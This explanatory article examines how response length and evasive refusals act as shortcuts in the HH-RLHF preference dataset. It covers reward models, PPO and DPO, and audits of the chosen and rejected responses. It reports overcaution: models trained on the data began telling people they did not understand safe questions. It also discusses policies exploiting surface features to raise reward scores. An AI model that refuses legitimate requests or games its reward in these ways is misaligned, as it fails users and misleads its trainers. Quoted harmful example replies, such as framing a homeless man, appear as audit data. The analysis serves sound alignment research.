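# Length and evasive refusal as surface shortcuts in helpful and harmless preference comparisons

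## How helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are collected and used

Chat assistants begin as language models, programs that a developer trains to continue text. A second round of training adjusts the model to answer in ways people want. Developers often base this second round on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. The prompt, the "chosen" response and the "rejected" response make up a preference pair. Researchers call the wider method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

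A preference pair records which response was chosen but not why. The chosen response tends to be the longer one in pairs about helpfulness, but is often shorter or evasive in pairs about harmlessness. An evasive response avoids the request without explaining why or offering anything useful. A model can therefore predict many of the labels from length or a stock refusal phrase, without judging what the responses contain. Both patterns occur in HH-RLHF (the first two letters stand for "helpful and harmless"), a public collection of about 170,000 pairs from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company gathered the comparisons and trained assistants on them.

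### Two examples

Anthropic's written guidance for the helpful task includes a question from a cat owner who has just got a dog and wants the two to get along. One response calls the pets cute and asks for a fuller description of them. Another, more than four times as long, recommends introducing the animals slowly and under control, giving each a safe place to retreat to, and seeing a vet, breeder or trainer if serious problems arise. The guidance rates the advice as a great response and faults the request for a description as indirect, since nobody needs to know what the pets look like to start helping.

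*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives a mild example for harmlessness. A person asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. One response names an invented app that can do it. The other calls the idea an invasion of privacy, advises against it and warns of legal trouble. The researchers had a model write the warning as a revision of its first answer, so the two responses are not from HH-RLHF, but they have the same form. In a preference pair, the warning would be chosen and the response naming the app rejected. A flat "I can't answer that" would probably also be chosen over the response naming the app, even though it gives the person no information.

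### How Anthropic collected the pairs

Workers held open-ended conversations with a model through a chat interface. At each turn the worker wrote a message, saw two responses (from the same model or two different ones), and picked one on a graded scale of preference. The conversation continued from the response the worker had picked, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the worker used the weakest setting, so near-ties are missing. They otherwise ignored the strength of the preference, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

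Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters, but the models improved as the project went on. The comparisons fall into three tranches.

| Tranche | Source of the responses | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to imitate its own behavior under a prompt full of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of several samples, most often 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
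| Online | Models that had already gone through RLHF, replaced roughly weekly over about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

About 95% of the harmless comparisons involve the earliest and weakest model, while over 60% of the helpful ones involve its successors. Any difference between the two splits, such as in response length, may therefore be due to the models, the instructions, or both.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the released data and counted 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. The helpful split supplies 118,263 of the training pairs and 6,240 of the test pairs, a little under three quarters of each. They also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the original work and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data as a benchmark for preference training or cited the work as background.

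Researchers still use it this way. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) applies it to a recent open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark for alignment research. The second paper removes samples of more than 512 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) and trains on 35,908 harmless and 34,873 helpful pairs, a nearly even mixture. Two results reported "on HH-RLHF" may therefore come from models trained on quite different proportions of the two splits.

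### Picking the better response and picking the worse one

In the helpful task, workers asked for advice, information or help with a piece of writing, and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmless task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior (red teaming) and picked the *more harmful* response. The response they did not pick is labeled "chosen" in the harmless split.

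Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, gave two reasons for this design. Models produce different text each time, so two responses per turn double a worker's chances of getting a harmful one. The workers' choices also provide pairs for training a model to score harmlessness. In early trials, Bai and colleagues tried the reverse design, asking workers to provoke harm but pick the least harmful response. Some workers found this confusing and made errors.

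Because each red-teaming conversation continued from the worse response, the prompt for a later comparison often contains harmful text that the assistant has already written. The label marks only the less bad of the two responses, and Chehbouni and colleagues judged that many chosen responses were themselves harmful or failed to answer. Bai and colleagues came to regret continuing from the worse response, which they thought had made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They advised others to let workers move conversations in the better direction.

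### What workers were told, and how far researchers agreed with them

Anthropic deliberately left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined for its workers. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to rely on their own intuitions, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked one. Ganguli and colleagues also did not define "harmful", which they considered complex and subjective. Their red-teaming instructions asked workers to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and gave a short list of example topics. Workers interpreted these instructions very differently. The prompts that Chehbouni and colleagues found in the harmless split include questions about violent crime and a question about what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

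Besides the basic instruction, workers on the helpful task could open a longer page with worked examples. The page warned them against responses that invent facts or web addresses, or that fill time with irrelevant chatter. For a question about the price of flights from Dallas to Atlanta, it described a response saying only that the assistant cannot search the internet as good, but less helpful than one that admits this and adds a rough estimate. The guidance therefore favored longer responses when the added text was helpful, but never asked for length itself.

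Agreement with researchers is one measure of how well the workers' labels tracked quality. On about 320 test pairs, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. They called this poor next to similar projects. The figure is rough because a sample of that size has a margin of error of around five points either way. Bai and colleagues also suspected that this sample was unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

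Even so, the result leaves much room for shortcuts. If a careful reader agrees with the label in fewer than two pairs out of three, a crude feature needs only a modest correlation with the labels to predict them about as well as careful reading does. The reward model, trained on workers' choices, agreed with the workers more often than the researchers did, so it had evidently learned patterns in those choices that the researchers did not share. Some of these patterns may be reasonable differences of taste and others may be surface features, but we can't tell which are which from agreement rates alone.

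Early in the project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, and Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of their 324 red-teamers made about 80% of the attacks. Anthropic selected its regular workers by spot-checking the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement with anyone else's labels. The habits of a few dozen people could therefore noticeably affect the labels.

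### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model trained on these choices reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single score r(x, y). Anthropic's 2022 papers call it a preference model. In Bai and colleagues' version, the model reads the whole conversation but scores only the final response.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

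P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice:

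loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training makes a large update toward reversing the order.

This formula doesn't refer to helpfulness or harm, so any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses can be used to lower the loss. Suppose a reward model can detect only which of two responses is longer, and the longer one is chosen in 60% of pairs. The loss is lowest when the model scores the longer response log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. A real reward model detects far more than length, and what it learns about content can account for some of the same choices. But if it learns about content incompletely, and length still helps predict the remaining choices, giving some credit for length will lower the loss further.

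### From a reward model to an assistant

The language model that developers then train against these scores is called the policy. Its objective is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for its own outputs have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from such responses to reach higher scores.

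Bai and colleagues weighted the divergence penalty by a very small β of 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty stayed below 0.1 points. A lead of 0.1 points moves a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. They remarked that the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. A penalty this small does little to stop a policy that has found an easy way to raise its score.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of the two main methods used in experiments on HH-RLHF. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. PPO also clips each update to limit how much a single batch of scores can change the policy. Because the policy generates new responses throughout training, it can drift toward kinds of response that no worker compared. In its main runs, Anthropic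 capped responses at 128 tokens, regardless of the reward model's scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β). Turning this around expresses the reward in terms of the policy: r equals β · log(policy probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses are compared. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself, which training can apply to the preference pairs directly:

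loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]),

where π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. Chehbouni and colleagues followed a common recipe on HH-RLHF, with one pass of ordinary training on the chosen responses and then two passes of DPO with β at 0.1. In this recipe the chosen responses shape the model twice, first as text to imitate and then as winners of comparisons.

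### Surface shortcuts

A surface shortcut is an easily detected feature that predicts the label in the data without being what the label was meant to measure. Web addresses may be one such shortcut. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred responses containing addresses that did not work. An address makes an answer look well sourced, and a program can detect one without understanding the surrounding text.

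Length and refusal are harder cases because each is sometimes part of what makes a response good. Useful advice about a dog and a cat takes more words than a remark about cute pets, and declining to help with the neighbor's wifi is right. Problems arise when a response's length or refusal doesn't match its quality. The guidance on the dog and the cat also includes a response in which the assistant claims to have consulted its son, an expert on farm animals. The guidance describes this response as misleading, yet it is longer than the one rated great, so always picking the longer response would get this pair wrong.

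Calling length or refusal a shortcut can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Is the feature in the labels?** Counting is enough to answer this. A researcher applies a simple rule, such as always picking the longer response, and measures its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the chosen response.
- **Does the reward model use it?** High scores for long responses do not settle the matter, since a model that judged only content would also produce them wherever the longer response is better. A sharper test uses conflict pairs, which researchers build so that the feature points to one response and quality to the other.
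- **Does the policy exploit it?** Here the evidence is a change in the policy's own writing during training: more words without more help, or refusals of requests that are safe to answer.

Even if the training labels correlate with a surface feature such as length, a reward model may learn enough about content to override that correlation. A policy trained against a reward model that overrates length may still write short answers if a token limit or a strong KL penalty constrains it. Answers can also grow longer in training simply because the starting model's answers were too thin.

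## How length differs between preferred and rejected responses

In HH-RLHF, the chosen response is on average about 8 tokens longer than the rejected one in the helpful split and about 11 tokens shorter in the harmless split. Most published figures combine the two splits and show a difference of only 3 or 4 tokens, which makes length look almost irrelevant.

### Measures of a length difference

Researchers measure length in tokens, words or characters (an English token is about four characters). For each pair, they subtract the rejected response's length from the chosen one's, so the difference is positive when the chosen response is longer. They can summarize these differences in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions.

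The mean difference is the easiest to find, because it equals the average length of the chosen responses minus the average length of the rejected ones, but a few very long responses can shift it. The median difference is the middle value of the differences within pairs. Outliers affect it less, but it can't be found by subtracting one group's median length from the other's. The share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer does not depend on the size of the gap. It is near 50% in balanced data and equals the accuracy of always picking the longer response.

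*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful preferences, reports that chosen responses in its medical training set average 221.4 tokens and rejected ones 235.1. The difference is −13.7 tokens, or −5.8% of the larger mean.

In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) analyzed a tenth of HH-RLHF and found that chosen responses were significantly longer than rejected ones (t = 4.12, p < 0.01). The p-value estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The t statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows, so even a tiny difference can be significant in a dataset as large as HH-RLHF.

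Even a small difference in average length can produce that result. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, with a standard deviation of about 74 in each group. The gap of 3.9 tokens is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. With 16,000 pairs, it would give a t-statistic of about 4.7, close to what Hauptvogel and colleagues found.

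They also used an unpaired test, which treats the chosen and rejected responses as two unrelated groups. Some prompts call for longer answers than others. A paired test removes that variation by using the difference within each pair, so it can usually detect smaller effects.

### Why only the last turn should count

The two transcripts in an HH-RLHF pair are identical up to the assistant's final response. Chehbouni and colleagues found that this shared part averages about 155 tokens in the training data, while the final responses average 70 to 73. About two thirds of a typical transcript is therefore the same in both.

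Including the shared text does not change the mean difference in length, because it cancels out when one length is subtracted from the other. It does shrink the relative difference, and it adds variation unrelated to the choice between responses, which weakens an unpaired test.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report an average of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, a relative difference of 1.7%. These averages almost certainly cover whole transcripts, because 956 characters divided by the 227 tokens of an average conversation and response is 4.2 characters per token, which is normal for English. Dividing by the tokens in the response alone would give 13. Chehbouni and colleagues measured only the final responses and found a relative difference of 4.3%, about two and a half times as large.

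### The two splits separately

Chehbouni and colleagues published average response lengths for the helpful split and for the whole dataset. They did not publish a figure for the harmless split, and neither did Park, Hauptvogel, Oprea or their co-authors. The harmless averages follow from the other two, however. Multiplying each average by its number of pairs gives total tokens, and subtracting the helpful total from the overall total leaves the harmless one. For the chosen responses in the training data,

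(160,800 × 72.7 − 118,263 × 84.7) / 42,537 ≈ 39.3 tokens.

The same calculation gives 50.4 tokens for the rejected responses, a difference of −11.1. The published averages have one decimal place, so rounding could change this difference by up to about 0.7 tokens. The test data give nearly the same result.

| Data | Pairs | Chosen (mean tokens) | Rejected (mean tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
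| Helpful, training | 118,263 | 84.7 | 76.5 | +8.2 |
| Helpful, test | 6,240 | 84.5 | 76.5 | +8.0 |
| Harmless, training (by subtraction) | 42,537 | 39 | 50 | −11 |
| Harmless, test (by subtraction) | 2,312 | 41 | 51 | −10 |
| Both, training | 160,800 | 72.7 | 69.6 | +3.1 |
| Both, test | 8,552 | 72.7 | 69.7 | +3.0 |

The chosen response is about 22% shorter than the rejected one in harmless pairs and about 11% longer in helpful pairs. Responses in the harmless split are much shorter overall, so the gap there is also larger in relative terms.

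This method recovers only mean lengths, so it can't show how many harmless pairs have a shorter chosen response. A minority of long rejected responses, such as full answers to dangerous requests, could account for much of the gap between the means.

### The pooling problem

An average over both splits can hide what happens in each. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 73% of pairs are helpful, with chosen responses 10 words longer, and 27% are harmless, with chosen responses 15 words shorter. The pooled difference is

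0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 15 ≈ +3 words.

A reader who saw only the +3 would conclude that length has little to do with preference, although it matters in both groups.

The real data show much the same pattern. Oprea and Bâra found that chosen responses were 2.87 words longer than rejected ones across the whole dataset, with differences close to zero in most pairs. They described the length bias as consistent but modest, which is accurate for the combined data but not for either split. They also concluded that length and the other features they studied have weak effects individually and matter more in combination. Pooling the splits would produce this result, because the effect of length reverses with the kind of request.

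The pooled figure also depends on how much of each split is included. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* used the two splits in nearly equal numbers. If the split averages above held for that selection, its chosen responses would be about 1.6 tokens shorter than its rejected ones. Two research groups could therefore both correctly report opposite length biases in "HH-RLHF".

Pooling does not fully explain why HH-RLHF has a smaller length gap than other datasets. In a study of how DPO lengthens a model's answers, Park and colleagues also measured a set of human-judged summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred summaries were only 2.7 tokens longer than the rejected ones, but summaries vary much less in length, so this gap was a fifth of a standard deviation. The 8-token gap in HH-RLHF's helpful split is about a ninth of the dataset's standard deviation.

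Hauptvogel and colleagues found that chosen responses were longer on average than rejected ones in all four datasets they examined. These were HH-RLHF; MT-Bench, in which mainly graduate students compared answers from six models; and two versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the answers. The t-statistic for MT-Bench was 5.92 with a sample of only 898, so its length gap, relative to the spread of lengths, must be several times larger than HH-RLHF's. This may be because the six models differed widely in ability and the stronger ones wrote answers that were both longer and better.

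The same analysis found that chosen responses had lower lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) than rejected ones. Length may partly explain this, because longer texts repeat more words.

### Why workers picked longer helpful responses

The length difference has opposite signs in the two splits partly because "chosen" in the harmless split marks the response that workers did *not* pick. In both tasks, the response workers picked was longer on average, by 8 tokens when they were choosing the more helpful response and by 11 when they were choosing the more harmful one.

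In the helpful comparisons, workers may prefer longer responses because they contain more useful information, or because length impresses workers who do not read closely. The preference for length would be a mistake only in the second case.

Chosen responses are probably longer partly because they contain more information. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the instructions for helpfulness comparisons asked workers to consider comprehensiveness as well as quality and accuracy. *SEAL* (2024), another audit of HH-RLHF, classified 78% of chosen responses as helpful, compared with 70% of rejected ones, and 87% as coherent, compared with 80%. Chosen responses therefore seem better as well as longer, although length may have influenced these classifications.

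A length gap can arise even without annotators. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined RLCD, a dataset built from HH-RLHF's prompts. Its creators had a model write both responses in each pair and steered it to make one better and the other worse, for instance by adding an instruction to be unhelpful. The intended better response was longer in 63.1% of pairs. Nobody read the responses to label them, so hurried reading can't have caused this gap.

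The case for hurried reading rests partly on plausibility. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may vote without reading both responses carefully and rely on length, tone or formatting, but it does not measure how often this happens. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning responses were systematically longer even when they were no better on the qualities that matter for patient safety, though workers may have valued something else in the extra text.

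One way to separate the explanations is to add length without adding information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) did this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, with GPT-4 as the judge. Repeating an answer three times, or filling it with broad, unrelated details, reduced its win rate against the original to below 50%. Answers written to be more detailed won more often, and answers written to be concise won less often. For this judge, added length helped only when it added relevant information. The result can't rule out that hurried reading leads people to prefer longer answers, since GPT-4 processes every word.

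People and GPT-4 judge length differently. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices on HH-RLHF with the workers' choices. The workers tended to favor longer answers, but GPT-4 often picked the longer answer even where the workers had preferred the shorter one. The paper left open whether the longer answers were better.

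The most direct test on people is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practicing attorneys compared legal documents that a model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the researchers ran a second experiment to separate quality from length. They kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was now longer by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the original attorneys then made 300 new judgments on pairs they had seen before.

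The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part Q that stays the same when the lengths are reversed and a part L that changes sign:

before = 50% + Q + L, and after = 50% + Q − L.

Solving these equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The estimate of the remaining share is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 57%. More importantly, the rewritten documents may have contained more useful analysis as well as more words, so Yang and colleagues do not treat L as a measure of pure length bias.

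In the original legal comparisons, attorneys preferred the better document 64.0% of the time when the length gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with no clear trend. If people value the information that extra length adds, a larger gap should usually produce a stronger preference, at least up to a point. The attorneys may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was.

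*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual responses, found that people's preference for the longer answer grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspected that the longest answers contained gibberish, which would mean that the people judging them read closely enough to notice it.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but we can't tell from this evidence how much each contributes in HH-RLHF. Responses in its helpful split average about 80 tokens, or 60 words. The legal documents often differed in length by several hundred words, so the attorneys had far more reason to skim. A better test would be to have an editor shorten the longer response in each HH-RLHF pair without removing any information, then have workers judge the pairs again.

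### Why chosen harmless responses are shorter

The simplest explanation for the pattern in the harmless comparisons is that a shorter response contains less to object to. Suppose, for illustration, that each sentence has a 10% chance of containing something harmful, independently of the others. A three-sentence response would be harmless 73% of the time (0.9³), and a five-sentence response 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Chehbouni and colleagues report that the instructions had workers consider only which response was more harmful, so useful extra text did not count in a longer response's favor.

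Alternatively, length may matter only because it indicates the kind of response. A response that complies with a harmful request has to supply the requested content, while one that declines or misses the point can stop after a sentence. Singhal and colleagues suggest that short responses, such as those that abstain from answering, are often harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues classified 44.5% of the chosen harmless responses they examined as failures to perform, such as when the assistant repeated the question or said it did not understand. Many of these would be short.

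Word counts by Hauptvogel and colleagues give some support to both explanations. In their sample of HH-RLHF, words from a list of harmful terms appeared 26% more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones (779 times against 616). Rejected responses in the harmless split are about 28% longer, so if most of these words came from that split, the extra text alone could explain the difference. Words from a separate list of offensive terms appeared 59% more often in rejected responses (221 against 139), which is more than length alone would explain. The comparison is rough because the counts combine both splits.

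A cleaner test, which none of these analyses includes, would use only harmless pairs in which both responses engage with the request. If the shorter response still tended to be chosen, brevity itself would be an advantage, but if the length gap disappeared, length would mainly be a sign of evasion.

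## What annotators preferred when the request was harmful

Length alone is not enough to tell whether a short response to a harmful request is a refusal, a misunderstanding or brief bad advice, so Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the chosen responses in the harmless split. Only 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% failed to answer it in any useful way, and 43.7% were still harmful. Two other analyses of HH-RLHF found refusals equally common among chosen and rejected responses. Much of this apparent conflict comes from different definitions of refusal, and averaging over the helpful and harmless splits may explain some of the rest.

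### Five kinds of response

The request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi could receive any of these replies, which are invented for illustration.

| Kind of response | Possible reply | Evasive? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | Yes |
| Refusal with reasons | "I won't help, because it would invade your neighbor's privacy and could be a crime." | No |
| Redirection | "You could ask your neighbor to share the connection, or I can help you compare cheap plans." | No |
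| Failure to understand | "Sorry, I don't understand the question." | Yes |
| Compliance | "Sure, install this app and pick their network." | No |

A bare refusal and a failure to understand are both evasive, because each avoids the request without giving a reason or anything useful. The model may really be confused in the second case, but the person learns just as little. Bai and colleagues made a similar distinction in *Constitutional AI*. They noted that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless, and they wanted one that always explains why it refuses.

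These kinds of response differ greatly in length. *ALERT* (2024), a benchmark for testing the safety of language models, contrasts two replies to someone who asks how to buy and use illegal drugs. The evasive reply is a nine-word apology. The recommended reply also declines, but it takes 86 words because it describes the health and legal risks and suggests medical help for addiction. Chosen responses in the harmless split average about 30 words, so refusals this long can't have been typical.

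Neither brevity nor a stock phrase reliably identifies evasion. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from a safety training dataset and found that most of the refusals opened with a refusal phrase and then gave reasons. A search for "I'm sorry" would not separate these from bare refusals. Evasive responses can also be long. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which studies requests for help getting around unjust or absurd rules, has a separate category for responses that "deflect", meaning they contain substantial material but do not help.

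### What the audit found

Chehbouni and colleagues first read 400 conversations to identify the kinds of response they contained. They then applied the resulting three categories to a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 chosen harmless conversations. They did not dispute the workers' judgments of which requests were harmful and looked only at the assistant's replies.

Annotators called a response acceptable if the assistant refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful and gave advice. In one example, a person calls old people dirty and a burden to society. The assistant says this sounds unfair and offers to talk about the person's views and feelings.

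The unhelpful category covers responses that are harmless only because the model failed to perform. The assistant might produce nonsense, repeat the question, say it does not understand or ask for more information. When one person asked for a list of perverse words, the assistant produced only an unfilled placeholder.

The harmful category covers responses that answer the harmful request or express harmful opinions about minority groups. In one example, a person wants to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the assistant offers to help and then recommends advertisements for slaves on the dark web. An annotator still preferred this response to the alternative.

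The unhelpful category closely matches failure to understand, although it includes some possibly reasonable requests for clarification. The acceptable category includes explained refusals, redirections, and bare refusals made on safety grounds. The share of evasive responses is therefore roughly 44.5%. It could reach 56.3% only if every acceptable response were a bare refusal, and the example about old people shows that at least one was not.

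In almost half of the pairs, then, a response in which the model failed at its task carries the label "chosen". Chehbouni and colleagues found it understandable that workers preferred a failed response to a toxic one, but warned that a model trained on such pairs could learn to produce failures. (Models they trained on the full dataset did begin telling people that they did not understand safe questions.)

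For harmful requests, Chehbouni and colleagues describe an "illusion of choice", in which workers appear to have picked a good response when both options were bad. In their example, a person claiming to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. One response asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from instead. The other suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The first is the "harmless" response in this pair. It is also longer, at 24 words against 16, and it isn't evasive.

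If the chosen response is harmful and the worker correctly identified the worse one, the rejected response must be at least as harmful. For most of the sample, this is an inference, because Chehbouni and colleagues labeled only the chosen responses. Pairs of similar responses seem common across HH-RLHF. In *SEAL*, GPT-4 labeled every response as helpful or not and as harmless or not, and in 73% of pairs both responses received the same two labels.

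### How reliable the percentages are

With about 4,200 conversations, sampling error is only around 1.5 percentage points for the two large categories. The labels are a bigger source of uncertainty, because the researchers did the labeling themselves and each conversation received only one label.

To check for disagreement, they labeled 400 randomly selected conversations a second time. The totals were similar, with 184 and 183 unhelpful responses, 162 and 170 harmful ones, and 54 and 60 acceptable ones. (The second set of figures adds up to 413, so at least one of them must be a misprint.) But Cohen's kappa was only 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

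With categories of these sizes, two people labeling at random would agree about 40% of the time. A kappa of 0.50 therefore means that the labels matched in about 70% of conversations:

0.40 + 0.50 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.70.

Around 120 of the 400 conversations received different labels, but the differences mostly cancelled out in the totals, so the percentages are more reliable than any single label. The percentages could still all be off in the same direction, because people working on the same project may share a view of what is acceptable.

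The boundaries of harm were unclear in the disputed cases. In one, the assistant said it would not describe itself as in favor of the Black Lives Matter movement, because it wished the movement would be less confrontational. One annotator called this harmful and another called it acceptable. In another case, the assistant explained a question using a stereotype about gay people, then said it still did not understand. The annotators disagreed about whether this was harmful or merely unhelpful.

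Chehbouni and colleagues also trained a classifier on their labels and ran it over the entire harmless split. It produced a similar distribution, but this is weak confirmation because the classifier learned from the same judgments. On held-out examples, it correctly classified 81% of harmful responses and 79% of unhelpful ones, but only 52% of acceptable ones.

### Other safety datasets

Safety data can have a much lower failure rate than HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues labeled the 58 conversations about harm in the "HHH" evaluation, a small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in the BIG-bench collection. They judged 62% acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful. With so few conversations, the 62% could be off by 12 points, but it is still far above the 11.8% in HH-RLHF. According to Bai and colleagues, Anthropic researchers wrote these conversations and ranked the responses,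 so they had more control over quality than workers who had to choose between two responses from a model.

BeaverTails is a closer comparison. It contains more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs, built partly from HH-RLHF. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and then ranked the answers. They labeled 45% of the preferred answers harmful, nearly the same as the 43.7% in HH-RLHF. But when Chehbouni and colleagues applied their classifier to the harmless conversations in BeaverTails, it marked only 19% as unhelpful, compared with 79% of the harmless chosen responses in their HH-RLHF sample (44.5 of 56.3 percentage points).

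This comparison is rough because the classifier was trained only on HH-RLHF. It still suggests that the higher-ranked of two model responses is often harmful, whereas the very high rate of failed answers is more specific to HH-RLHF. That rate could be high because HH-RLHF relied on Anthropic's earliest and weakest model for harmless comparisons.

### Two analyses that found no difference in refusals

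Two studies found refusals about equally common among chosen and rejected responses, although refusals might be expected to appear more often among chosen ones if workers favored evasion. In *SEAL*, GPT-4 labeled 4.8% of each group as refusals. Oprea and Bâra found refusal rates of 72–73% in both groups and concluded that refusal does not strongly distinguish them.

Both analyses imply that refusal makes little difference, but their estimates of how common it is differ by a factor of 15, so they can't have been measuring the same thing. The mixing of the two splits, the inclusion of earlier turns and the definition of refusal could explain both this gap and the conflict with the audit.

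#### Mixing the two splits

Both analyses combine the helpful and harmless pairs. This hides the effect of length, and it could also hide an effect of refusal, because a refusal is often the better response to a harmful request but the worse response to an ordinary one.

*SEAL*'s 4.8% amounts to about 7,700 refusals among the chosen responses and as many among the rejected ones, but these equal totals could hide a gap in harmless pairs. The helpful split has 2.8 times as many pairs as the harmless split, so if refusals were 5 points more common among chosen than rejected responses in harmless pairs, a gap of 1.8 points in the other direction in helpful pairs would make the combined rates equal. The largest possible gap in harmless pairs is 18 points (7,700 out of 42,537), which would require all the chosen refusals to be in the harmless split and all the rejected ones in the helpful split.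 The real gap is almost certainly much smaller and could be zero.

Other results suggest that the effect of refusal depends on context. When Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model their refusal indicator along with the text, its pairwise accuracy rose from 72% to 74%, even though the indicator was about equally common in chosen and rejected responses. This was the smallest gain among the four features they tested, but it is consistent with refusal having opposite effects in the helpful and harmless splits. *SEAL* also found that a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF scored refusals higher, other things being equal.

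*Dataset Featurization* (2025) found what looks like the opposite of the audit's pattern. In a linear model of preferences in HH-RLHF, the feature "implies a misunderstanding" had a weight of −0.215, among the largest in magnitude of the 50 features, so confused responses tended to lose. This makes sense if helpful pairs dominated the estimate, since a confused reply to an ordinary question is not much use. The weight doesn't show whether confusion was also a disadvantage when the request was harmful.

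#### Including earlier turns

A refusal in the shared part of a conversation appears in both transcripts, so it can't distinguish them. Such refusals don't explain *SEAL*'s result, because GPT-4 was given the whole conversation for context but instructed to judge whether the last response was a refusal.

Oprea and Bâra's figures probably include evasive phrases from the earlier turns that both transcripts share, because the average lengths they report match whole transcripts. In one of their sample pairs, about pranks on a classmate, the assistant says in a shared earlier turn that it doesn't really understand the question. If 65% of pairs had such phrases in the shared text, for example, a real 10-point gap between the final responses would appear as 3.5 points, because only the other 35% of pairs could show a difference.

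But earlier turns can't account for a rate of 72%. If a conversation contained three assistant turns, and each was a refusal as often as in *SEAL*, at most about 14% of transcripts would contain a refusal. Oprea and Bâra's indicator must therefore have responded to many things that GPT-4 did not consider refusals. They describe it only as "binary or probabilistic", so it isn't clear what triggered it. A phrase search can easily go wrong, as the same prank conversation shows. In the rejected response, the assistant first doubts that it can do exactly what the person wants, then suggests filling the classmate's locker with dog poop.

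#### Defining refusal

*SEAL* counted a response as a refusal only if it refused "to comply with the human's request". Under this definition, an assistant that says it doesn't understand or repeats the question has not refused.

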